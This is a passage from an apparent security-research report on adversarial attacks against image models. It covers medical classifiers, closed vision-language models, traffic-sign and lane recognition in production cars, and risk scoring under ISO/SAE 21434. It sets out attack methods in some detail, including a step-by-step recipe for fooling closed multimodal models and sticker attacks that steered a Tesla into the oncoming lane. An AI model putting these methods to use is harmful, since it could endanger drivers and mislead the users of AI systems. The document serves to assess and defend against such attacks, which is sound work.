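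Secrecy helps the defender more when the attacker guesses badly. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the ImageNet target has no defense gets 30.01 instead of 36.41, and on CIFAR-10 the same mistake lowers the attacker's result by 13.79 points. But a sensible attacker will assume that a safety-critical product has some defense. The attacker in this game also cannot hedge by combining defended and undefended surrogates in one ensemble.

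Defending a model reduces its errors under attack far more than hiding the defense does. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows what defense, if any, the model uses causes an error rate of 85.55% on undefended models and 29.47% on defended ones.

### Shared pretraining and private data

Fenaux and colleagues assume that a transfer attacker has the target's training data, or very similar data. Makers of medical software often keep their training data private, but they also often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Using such a network may help an attacker more than keeping the data private hinders them.

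Bortsova and colleagues tested both effects on three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in retina photographs, classifying diseases in chest X-rays, and spotting breast cancer that has spread in images of lymph-node tissue. They used two common architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, and trained each with and without ImageNet pretraining. The attacker couldn't query the target and could change each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, little enough to be barely visible. These are the AUC scores for a pretrained target when both sides train on the same medical images:

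| Attacker's surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pretrained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Not pretrained, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

A score of 0.00 is much worse than guessing, because it means the classifier ranked practically every healthy eye above every diseased one. For the retina classifier, matching the pretraining mattered far more than matching the architecture. An attacker who used the wrong architecture but the same pretraining lowered the score to 0.24, while one who used the right architecture but trained from scratch lowered it only to 0.80.

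For lymph nodes, by contrast, attacks worked better between two models trained from scratch with the same architecture (0.41) than between two pretrained ones (0.61). Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining helped the attacker more on tasks where it also improved the clean score. It raised that score by 0.08 for retinas and 0.03 for X-rays, but did nothing for lymph nodes. Perhaps a model that gains little from pretraining also retains little of it, so knowing the base model wouldn't help an attacker much. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only three tasks.

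To test the effect of private training data, the researchers split each dataset in two, with no patient in both halves, and trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. When the architectures matched, using separate data made the attack substantially weaker in all three tasks. When the architectures differed, it weakened the attack much further only for the retina classifier. The two halves came from the same sources, so data from a company's own scanners and patients would probably differ from an attacker's public data more than the halves differed from each other.

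Bortsova and colleagues then tested targets trained on a tenth as many images, which is closer to the position of a small company with its own data. Attacks from surrogates trained on other patients had hardly any effect on these targets when they were trained from scratch. The attacks had more effect on pretrained targets, this time in all three tasks. But small companies also need pretraining most, since without it the retina and X-ray models performed clearly worse on clean images.

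This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that training data made a difference of only 2 to 5 points. The most likely reason is that a close substitute for CIFAR-10 is easy to find. The medical study used larger images, established architectures and more conservative perturbations, so I am inclined to give it more weight for a real product, although its models had not been deployed either.

An attacker may not need any medical images to fool a medical image classifier. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested classifiers for skin lesions, retina scans and chest X-rays against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different images. The researchers computed effective perturbations from everyday photographs instead of the medical training set. They think this worked because the networks had been pretrained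 on natural images. The study doesn't show that an attacker can do without a good copy of the model.

A shared base model also lets one attack work on several products. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of attacks in ophthalmology, cites a warning by Finlayson and colleagues that most of the best published methods in medical imaging have the same basic structure, which makes it easier to attack many systems at once. The review adds that medical images are highly standardized, so an attack on them doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position, as a sticker on a road sign does. The warehouse robot's detector, like the retina classifier, is fine-tuned from a shared base model, but its input is harder for an attacker to manipulate.

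### Closed vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in an image and answers in words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models but keep the weights private, so attacks on them are a good test of whether secrecy protects a model. The attacker's surrogates are usually versions of CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image's content.

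Li and colleagues published a simple attack of this kind, M-Attack, in March 2025. It makes a source picture pass for a chosen target picture:

1. Crop a random part of each picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarge both crops to full size.
2. Compute the embeddings of both crops with three different CLIP models.
3. Change each pixel value slightly in the direction that brings the embeddings closer together, on average over the three models.
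4. Repeat 300 times, never moving any value more than 16 levels out of 255 from the original.

The attacker then submits the finished picture once. Li and colleagues asked the closed model to caption both the altered picture and the target picture, and had another language model score the captions' similarity. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. By that standard, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

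A threshold of 0.3 is generous, but Li and colleagues also report a stricter measure. They labeled each target picture by hand with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the caption. On GPT-4o, 54% of captions matched at least half the keywords, and only 13% matched them all. The 13% figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs the model to report a particular scene in detail, though the 95% may be enough for one who wants it to overlook a dog.

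The attacks have since improved. Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 averages over several crops at each step and uses a more varied set of surrogates. They report that it raised success from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) went further by matching small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, varying the brightness and color balance during the optimization, and adding two surrogates that aren't CLIP models. They required a similarity score of at least 0.5 and used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model.

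| Attack | Closed model | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, tested by Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Similarity above 0.3 | 95% |
| M-Attack, tested by Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | All keywords in the caption | 13% |
| M-Attack, tested by Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 28.5% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack | GPT-5.5 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 69.6% |
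| Jia and colleagues' attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 61.4% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack | Claude Opus 5 | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 75.6% |
| Jia and colleagues' attack | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 81.2% |

The threshold changed along with the model between the 95% and 28.5% results, so the fall doesn't show that the models have become more robust. The two rows for GPT-5.5 are a fairer comparison because only the attack differs, and the newer attack more than doubled the success rate. The order of the companies has also changed. Claude 3.5 was by far the hardest target for M-Attack in 2025, but Claude Opus 5 is an easier target than GPT-5.6 Sol for the newer attack.

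Compression did little to stop the surrogate-based attack that Jia and colleagues tested, although it defeated most of the query attacks that Panebianco and colleagues tested. Jia and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning the images before passing them to six commercial models. JPEG compression reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best method, a neural network designed to remove adversarial changes, still left it at 58.7%. An attack that works across several surrogates and many altered views probably depends less on the fine detail that compression destroys.

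Researchers can only partly explain why these attacks transfer so well. Jia and colleagues note that many vision-language models use pretrained image encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses, but outsiders don't know what components the closed models use. Li and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to fool as their ordinary counterparts (94% for o1, against 95% for GPT-4o), possibly because each pair shares its vision components and the reasoning takes place only in text. Models from different companies may also be alike because they are trained on similar images and captions.

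The results apply less directly to a perception model in a vehicle, because these were digital attacks. Success also depended on the size of the change. When Li and colleagues allowed changes of only 4 levels out of 255 instead of 16, success on GPT-4o dropped from 95% to 26%. Still, the best attacks succeeded more than half the time without querying the targets or having access to their weights, architecture or training data.

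### Which secrets slow the attacker down

The name of the base model looks like the most useful thing to keep secret, at least for a product that owes much of its accuracy to pretraining. It is also hard to keep secret, and an attacker who can't try the few candidates one at a time can combine them all in one ensemble. A maker gets more lasting protection by training a model from scratch on private data, provided that data really differs from what is public, but the model will be less accurate if the data is scarce.

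Knowing the target model's architecture helps an attacker less than most threat models suggest. It made a clear difference in the medical study when the attacker had matched everything else, but attackers now routinely build surrogates from several architectures at once, and attacks on closed vision-language models show how effective this can be. There is little point in hiding whether the model has a defense.

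Secret preprocessing could in principle work better. RAND's Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in a way the attacker couldn't copy, which made attacks much less effective whatever else the attacker knew. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20%, because image networks rely on neighboring pixels staying together. Ordinary resizing and compression harm the model far less, but they also seem to hinder attacks far less.

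The value of stealing a model's weights depends on how closely the attacker's best surrogate matches the model. If an attacker can train or download a close relative, stealing the weights adds little, as in RAND's experiment. If the best available surrogate is a poor match, as with Zhou and colleagues' phone models, the weights can turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. When a maker fine-tunes a well-known public model on public data, the weights may be its least valuable secret, even if it spends heavily on encrypting them.

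## How the attacks fare on commercial cars and in field trials

Most of the success rates so far are for a model processing one image at a time. A car's camera captures the same sign in dozens of frames, and the car combines the model's outputs before changing its dashboard display or applying the brakes. An attack achieves system-level success if it changes what the car displays or does. Its system-level success rate can be close to zero even when its rate against the model is high, but it can also exceed a modest rate against the model.

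### Thirty combinations on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues measured this gap on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they didn't test. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limits, and Car 2 both, so the researchers had five functions to attack.

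Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. These were RP₂ (Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, 2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They optimized each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. Across the five functions, this gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function.

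The team put up real stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove each car past at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The speed limit test used the later point because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

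Every car recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of the three runs. The other two, RP₂ built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

The results in those papers were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate (89.8%) and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP₂ had the lowest reported rate (18.9%) but produced one of the two successes. Fooling Car 2's stop-sign recognition also didn't help against the same car's speed-limit recognition.

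The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are hard to compare directly because the higher one is an average over frames or short distances, while the lower one counts whole approaches to a sign. The slow speed also made it harder to hide the sign. A car that starts 50 meters away takes about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so on the roof it had about six times as long to recognize the sign as on an ordinary road.

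Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of the five candidate brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. The figure therefore reflects the brands' popularity more than the number of cars that would behave the same way.

### Cars that remember signs

While looking for the cause of the failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, a behavior they call spatial memorization. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds and dropped it only after passing that place. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of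 the same object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

When a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign is much harder and faking one is easier, because a single detection early or late in the approach can be enough for the car to display the sign. Suppose an attack fails completely in the first half of the approach and succeeds completely in the second half. Its average success rate is 50%, but the car will display the sign whether the attacker was trying to hide a real one or fake one.

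Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. But memory can't explain which cars resisted. Car 1 withstood all six attacks on it despite showing no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, has it. The surrogates may have been a poor match for the models in most of the cars. Wang and colleagues say that finding the causes would take further study, since they could not inspect the cars' systems.

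### From frames to a whole approach

To estimate system-level success without buying cars, Wang and colleagues derived two formulas. Suppose a car can detect a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs to see the sign for a time t to memorize it. It then gets m = d/(vt) chances to do so. Divide the approach into n equal stretches and let fᵢ be the attack's per-frame success rate in stretch i. The chance of success over the whole approach is:

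hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − [(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. With five independent chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack works about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%.

The team then printed the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors on academic detectors at up to 30 meters, and applied the first formula. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors.

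| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attacker who has the weights does better on every per-frame measure, but for RP₂ and FTE the estimate for the whole approach is lower than in the transfer tests, because a hiding attack fails if it is weak over any part of the approach. White-box RP₂ succeeded almost every time beyond 20 meters but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 meters. White-box FTE fell to 3.1% between 15 and 20 meters. Over a whole approach, knowing the weights helps only if the attacker uses them to make the attack work at every distance.

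SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. The hiding version looks about three times as effective when judged frame by frame with white-box access. Over a whole approach, the appearing version does better, at 87.6% against 45.1%. In transfer tests the gap widens to 64.2% against 12.4%.

These estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the makers knows. The cars memorized the sign even when Wang and colleagues displayed it for one second, the shortest time they tried, so t is at most one second. The team averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds, about one camera frame, to one second. For white-box RP₂ at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and practically zero if t is one frame.

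The formula also assumes that the chances are independent, which strongly affects the result. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 95% of frames, and the car's camera captures the sign in 30 frames but the car needs to detect it in only one. If the frames are independent, the sticker hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Real frames aren't independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same sign in the same light from almost the same distance, and the same model processes both, so a sticker that fails in one will probably fail in the next. Which way this shifts the 21% depends on where the failures fall:

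- If the sticker always fails at one particular distance, every approach includes a few bad frames and the attack never succeeds.
- If it fails only when the sun is low, it may work in every frame of 95% of approaches and in no frame of the rest, so it succeeds 95% of the time.

The per-frame rate is 95% in both cases. Wu and colleagues' patch had no effect beyond 12 meters but worked in every frame between 8 and 4 meters, which is much closer to the first case. Testers who want a system-level figure therefore have to record complete approaches, because they can't calculate it from an average over frames.

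### Fake signs on production cars

If memory helps attackers who fake signs, fake signs should work better on real cars, and one recent test supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which shares two authors with the four-car study, describes an attack called DiffSign. It uses an image generator to draw a pattern that people see as graffiti or a logo but a detector identifies as a particular sign. Of 121 people shown such images, 21% thought they saw a real sign.

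The team drove two production cars past the patterns, ten times for each combination of sign and position, and watched the dashboard. Before each run, they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs. The researchers had no access to either car's perception model.

This is far better than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the two tests used different cars, signs and attack methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to memory. DiffSign also transfers unusually well. On eight academic detectors, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's fake stop sign, which hardly worked on any detector except the one it was built on.

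Displaying a fake sign on the dashboard is also a weaker result than making the car brake. The team tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in all ten runs but never for three older patterns. They explain that the detector recognized SIB's pattern only at short range, too late for the car to react. So a single detection may be enough to display a fake sign, but the detector must recognize the sign early for the car to stop.

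Many attack papers still report results only for the perception model. In *The Outline of Deception*, for instance, the physical test consists of photographing signs printed on A4 paper and running the target classifier on the photographs. The white-box success rate of nearly 80% is a reasonable measure of how well the pattern fools the classifier, but it doesn't show how a car would respond to a full-sized sign.

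### A patched Jeep seen from a drone

Zhang and colleagues at RAND used tiny digital images in their experiment on attackers' knowledge, but they also ran a field trial. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the target models to see how well the attack would still work in the field.

The target was a Jeep Wrangler driving around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The team attacked three detectors, each trained on a different set of images to cover a range of heights between them. The team designed the patches to work after printing and at different scales.

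In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. In the field, they worked only up to about 100 feet. At that height, a patch could make the detector draw two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole vehicle. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, although the models could still find the Jeep.

The 100-foot limit applies to this camera and these patches. A longer lens or a bigger patch would extend it. With the same camera, a patch must be ten times as wide to work at ten times the distance. RAND's team concludes that hiding something from military surveillance would take patches at least the size of football fields, which could protect a building but not a moving vehicle. The trial also has weaknesses as evidence. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, two weren't designed for desert scenes, and one often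 labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The main text describes the field results through sample frames and gives no detection rates.

RAND's team adds that even an attack with a 99% success rate would expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. At 30 frames a second, that is an average of one frame in every 100. They argue that a cleverly written program could track the vehicle from those frames.

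The average is right, but the conclusion depends on the misses being spread out. If they come in bursts, for instance whenever the vehicle turns, the detector might pick up the vehicle for 3.3 seconds and then lose it for five and a half minutes. That would still reveal the vehicle's position at one moment, which may be all an enemy needs, but would not produce a continuous track.

The trial suggests that the enemy state would struggle to hide vehicles from the military drone. That state has only a surrogate model, and Zhang and colleagues' attack failed at a modest height even though they had the real models. The trial tested only hiding, and RAND's team left decoys for future work. The results on road signs suggest that decoys could be easier than hiding.

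### Researchers who opened a Tesla

The best-known attacks on a production car come from people who had first broken into its computer, and they are now dated. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) used a Tesla Model S running 2018 software, with an Autopilot computer older than either of the two that the Berlin researchers glitched. The studies are still useful as examples of what an owner can do with one particular car.

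The lab had root access to the Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images to the neural networks and read their outputs. It first attacked the automatic wipers, which relied on a network that scores how likely the windshield is to be wet. Testing each image took at least a second, which was too slow for the gradient-estimating attacks the lab tried. It switched to particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate patterns (here 50) moves step by step towards the best ones found so far. The resulting change to the image was hardly visible to people, but it raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers.

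That pattern altered every pixel, so the lab could not reproduce it on a road. The lab then put a television in view of the car's camera and tested patterns on the car itself to find which ones worked. A texture resembling water or stone set off the wipers, but random speckles didn't, perhaps because the camera couldn't resolve them.

The lab then tried to make the car miss a real lane line and detect a fake one. Hiding a real line took patches so conspicuous that the researchers thought a driver would notice them, and they judged the system robust against this attack. Three small stickers on the ground at an intersection were enough to create a fake lane, and a car in Autosteer, the steering mode of Autopilot, followed them towards the oncoming lane. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and worn lines, which would help it detect a lane from very little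 evidence.

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), some of whom worked at the same lab, turned the second trick into a systematic method for creating false lanes. They located the camera image and the resulting lane map in the memory of the car's graphics processor. They described each sticker by its physical width, length, position and brightness, so that any solution could be placed on a real road. A search program then looked for the faintest sticker that produced the clearest lane.

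The most effective stickers were long and thin. On the road, one white strip 1 centimeter wide and 1.5 meters long was enough to make the network detect a lane. In a test at a crossroads, the car was traveling at over 40 km/h when it swerved 5.1 meters and continued in the oncoming lane, with nobody touching the wheel.

Jing and colleagues call their attack black-box because they assume an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the lane-detection module. But they had much better access than an ordinary owner, who sees lane lines on a screen. After a break-in and a good deal of reverse engineering, they could read a map of 640 by 416 values for every image. They could use it to tell whether a sticker that hadn't yet produced a lane was getting closer to producing one.

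Tesla dismissed the sticker attack as unrealistic "given that a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time", according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. When Jing and colleagues reported their version, Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behavior, stressed that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

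A driver supervising the car may be able to override it if they react in time, but a driverless car has nobody to do so. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested openpilot's lane centering with road patches designed to look like dirt. They reported a 100% collision rate in the scenarios they tested, including with automatic emergency braking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarizes the result as the car leaving its lane within a driver's normal reaction time.

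The details of this attack are also out of date, since openpilot no longer steers by lane lines. But it shows how different the outcome can be when researchers can study the whole driving system and design the attack around the car's path. The standard accuracy measures for lane detectors can miss this. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four types of detector and found that these measures did not reflect how robust each was when steering a simulated car.

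### Models that plan the path directly

Driving systems increasingly plan the path with one end-to-end model, as openpilot does. In three studies from 2026, researchers attacked such models in simulators, on recorded drives or on a small-scale car.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives. The same pattern had to work in every scene. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one recorded drive examined in detail, the patch doubled the collision rates of two planners, but neither planned a path that left the road or entered the wrong lane. No car had to follow these plans, and a production car might have a separate braking system, so the results may overstate the danger on the road.

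A planner that acts on every frame may also lack the protection that memory gives a sign recognizer. *AD$^2$* (2026) attacked end-to-end driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, by disturbing the camera signal, as an attacker might with sound or electromagnetic waves. Disturbing only some frames degraded the driving significantly. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning each steering error changed the camera's next view, so mistakes could build up. The paper notes that attack researchers still rarely test this way.

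An attacker may want to do more than cause a crash. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car and changes the displayed patch to try to lead the victim to a chosen place. The researchers tested this physically with a Donkey Car, a hobbyist's model car, using a phone as the screen. Testing a small car in a controlled space is a sensible first step, but its camera, speed and software differ greatly from those of a commercial car.

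Errors can shrink as well as grow as they pass through a driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the car after tracking, planning and control. Neither a planner's score on recorded scenes nor a detector's error rate is therefore enough to predict how a complete car will behave, even if the attacker has all the weights.

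### An attacker who can try again

The four-car study measured attacks by someone who makes one sticker at home and puts it on a sign without first testing it on the car. The average over all the stickers is the right figure for that attacker. An attacker who owns the car can try several stickers and keep the best, so that attack should be judged by whether any of them works.

On Car 2's stop-sign function, two of the six stickers worked every time. Someone picking one at random would have had a one-in-three chance of getting a reliable sticker, but an owner who tried all six would have found one. If a function counts as defeated when at least one sticker works reliably, the attacks defeated one function out of five, or 20%, instead of 6.67%. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for 14 signs with three passes each, or about three minutes per pass, so trying six stickers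 once each would take about 20 minutes.

Wang and colleagues were testing whether published attacks transfer, so they used ready-made stickers and didn't adapt them to the cars. A car's owner could adjust a sticker after each pass, train a surrogate on the car's responses, or find the distance at which the car first recognizes the sign and strengthen the pattern for it. The 28 failures therefore show only that those particular stickers didn't work on those cars. An owner who spent a few weeks adapting an attack might still succeed. The two Tesla teams, who did adapt their attacks to one car, got it to follow a lane that wasn't there.

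## Rating how feasible each attacker is

An owner who keeps adjusting a sticker is more likely to succeed than a vandal with a single try, but does more work, and a team that extracts the model's weights does far more still. Carmakers compare such attackers by rating attack feasibility, which *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) defines as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions in an attack path. The standard expresses risk as a combination of feasibility and impact, meaning the harm the attack would do. It is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment for the approval of new vehicle types, so carmakers have to produce ratings of some kind.

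### How the points work

The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a general procedure for evaluating the security of IT products. An analyst awards points for five kinds of effort and adds them up. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a guide to rating physical attacks on vehicle electronics, reproduce the annex's example values:

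| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, or how freely the attacker can get at the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
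| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A high total means a lot of effort, so it gives a low feasibility:

| Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Points rise unevenly with attack time. An attack that takes five weeks instead of four gains 13 points, enough to move it from high feasibility to low if it already had 7 or more. Other versions of the table exist. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe the scale from EVITA, an older European project on vehicle security. That scale gives 10 points for up to six months, while the standard's annex gives 17. Analysts should therefore state which table they used for a rating.

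### How many points secrecy is worth

Confidentiality affects the total through the score for knowledge of the item. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain EVITA's four levels by who is allowed to have the information. These levels have slightly different names from the standard's but carry the same points. The last column gives examples of them for the mass-market sign recognizer.

| Level | Points | Who has the information | Example |
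|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | Anyone | An architecture described in the supplier's papers |
| Restricted | 3 | Organizations that share it | Thresholds known to the supplier and the carmaker |
| Confidential | 7 | People inside one organization | Training images |
| Strictly confidential | 11 | A few individuals | Decrypted weights |

Secrecy alone can't bring an attack's rating below high feasibility, since 11 points alone still counts as high. It matters when other factors also add points. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) gives an example from outside perception, an attack that forges sensor readings on a car's internal network without setting off its alarms. A standard version of the attack needs confidential design data, while the paper's version learns what it needs from recorded network traffic. The paper's version scores 13 points lower, which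 raises the feasibility from low to high. On the annex's scale, going from confidential to public knowledge accounts for 7 of those points, so the other 6 must come from other factors.

The scale measures how many people are supposed to have the information, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to get. The supplier may let only five engineers see the decrypted weights, but it also ships an encrypted copy in every car. The rating already counts the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs to extract that copy, so adding another 11 points because the weights are strictly confidential would count the same obstacle twice. Breier and Hou avoid this with the rule that "Obscurity is not rated as resistance". They rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information that can't be recovered from a purchased unit.

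Adding points for the secrecy of the weights can change the rating. Suppose several experts with specialized equipment extract the weights and make a working sticker in under a month, then put it on a public sign. The attack scores 4 for time, 8 for expertise, 4 for equipment and 1 for the window of opportunity. The total is 17, which is medium feasibility. If an analyst adds 11 for the secrecy of the weights, the total rises to 28 and the feasibility is very low.

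### Three paths to the same sticker

The scores below are illustrative. All three paths end with a printed sticker on a sign that makes a car's sign recognizer misread it. Each total covers the whole path, from the first day of work to placing the sticker. The attacker can study their own car for as long as they like but has to reach a public sign without being stopped, so the window of opportunity is rated "easy" in every column.

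| Factor | Extract the weights, then attack them | Attack published weights | Attack through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
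| Total | 30 | 8 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |

Extraction is scored as months of work by people who know hardware, reverse engineering and machine learning, as in the Berlin team's attack on Tesla's computer. Using a surrogate takes more skill than using the published weights because the attacker has to choose and combine models so that the sticker also works on the target model.

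Suppose that one successful team posts the weights online. The next attacker can skip the extraction and start from the middle column, even though the car hasn't changed. The total falls from 30 to 8, and the feasibility rises from very low to high. Much the same would happen if an employee leaked the file. The inventory's entry on what would expose the weights therefore belongs beside any "very low" rating for extraction.

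### The easiest path sets the rating

When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests giving the threat the rating of its most feasible path. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the risk-analysis software company itemis, explains that "attackers don't roll dice, they choose the path with the least effort". In the table, the surrogate path already makes the threat highly feasible. Better encryption of the weights might raise the extraction path from 30 to 40 points, but the threat's rating would stay the same. A leak of the weights wouldn't change the rating either, because it is already the highest possible.

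Breier and Hou turn this into a test that works without adding up any points. Write v(P) for the list of five levels that a path P requires, and C(P) for the set of harms it can cause. Path P′ dominates path P if

C(P′) includes everything in C(P), and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in each of the five factors

While attackers can still use P′, improving the defenses against P cannot lower the risk. The surrogate path scores no higher than the extraction path on any factor (4, 6, 0, 1 and 0 points, compared with 17, 8, 0, 1 and 4), so it passes the second half of the test.

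The first half is harder because it requires knowing whether a surrogate sticker can do everything a white-box sticker can. If the surrogate only produces fake speed limits, while someone with the weights could hide stop signs at every distance, the extraction path leads to a harm that the surrogate path doesn't. The extraction path then needs its own rating, and protecting the weights is worthwhile again.

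The points don't show this because they measure effort and leave out the chance of success. In the four-car study by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, surrogate and function had no effect, yet making and placing any of those stickers would be rated highly feasible. An analyst could object that the standard's definition refers to "successfully" carrying out the attack, so a sticker that fails doesn't count. On that reading, the attacker has to keep working until a sticker succeeds, and the extra work counts as elapsed time. If adapting the sticker takes more than a month, the surrogate path goes from 11 points to 24, and from high feasibility to low. The weights would then be worth protecting, because publishing them would raise the threat's rating from low back to high.

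Both readings are valid, but a rating of "high" or "low" alone doesn't show which one the analyst used. Analysts should therefore report the measured transfer rate with the rating, along with the system it comes from and the number of attempts the attacker had. On the defender's side, ud din and Ahmed found a similar gap. Their attack set off each of the car's monitors at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 66% to 100% for older attacks. The ordinary calculation still gave their attack and four of the older ones the same maximum risk. They added a risk measure that accounts for the detection rate.

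The total also doesn't depend on who the attacker is. A path with 30 points is too difficult for a vandal but may be routine for the enemy state that wants to deceive the military drone. The standard covers only road vehicles, and a tester who uses its points for another product should compare the total with what that product's likely attackers are able to do.

### Objections to the method

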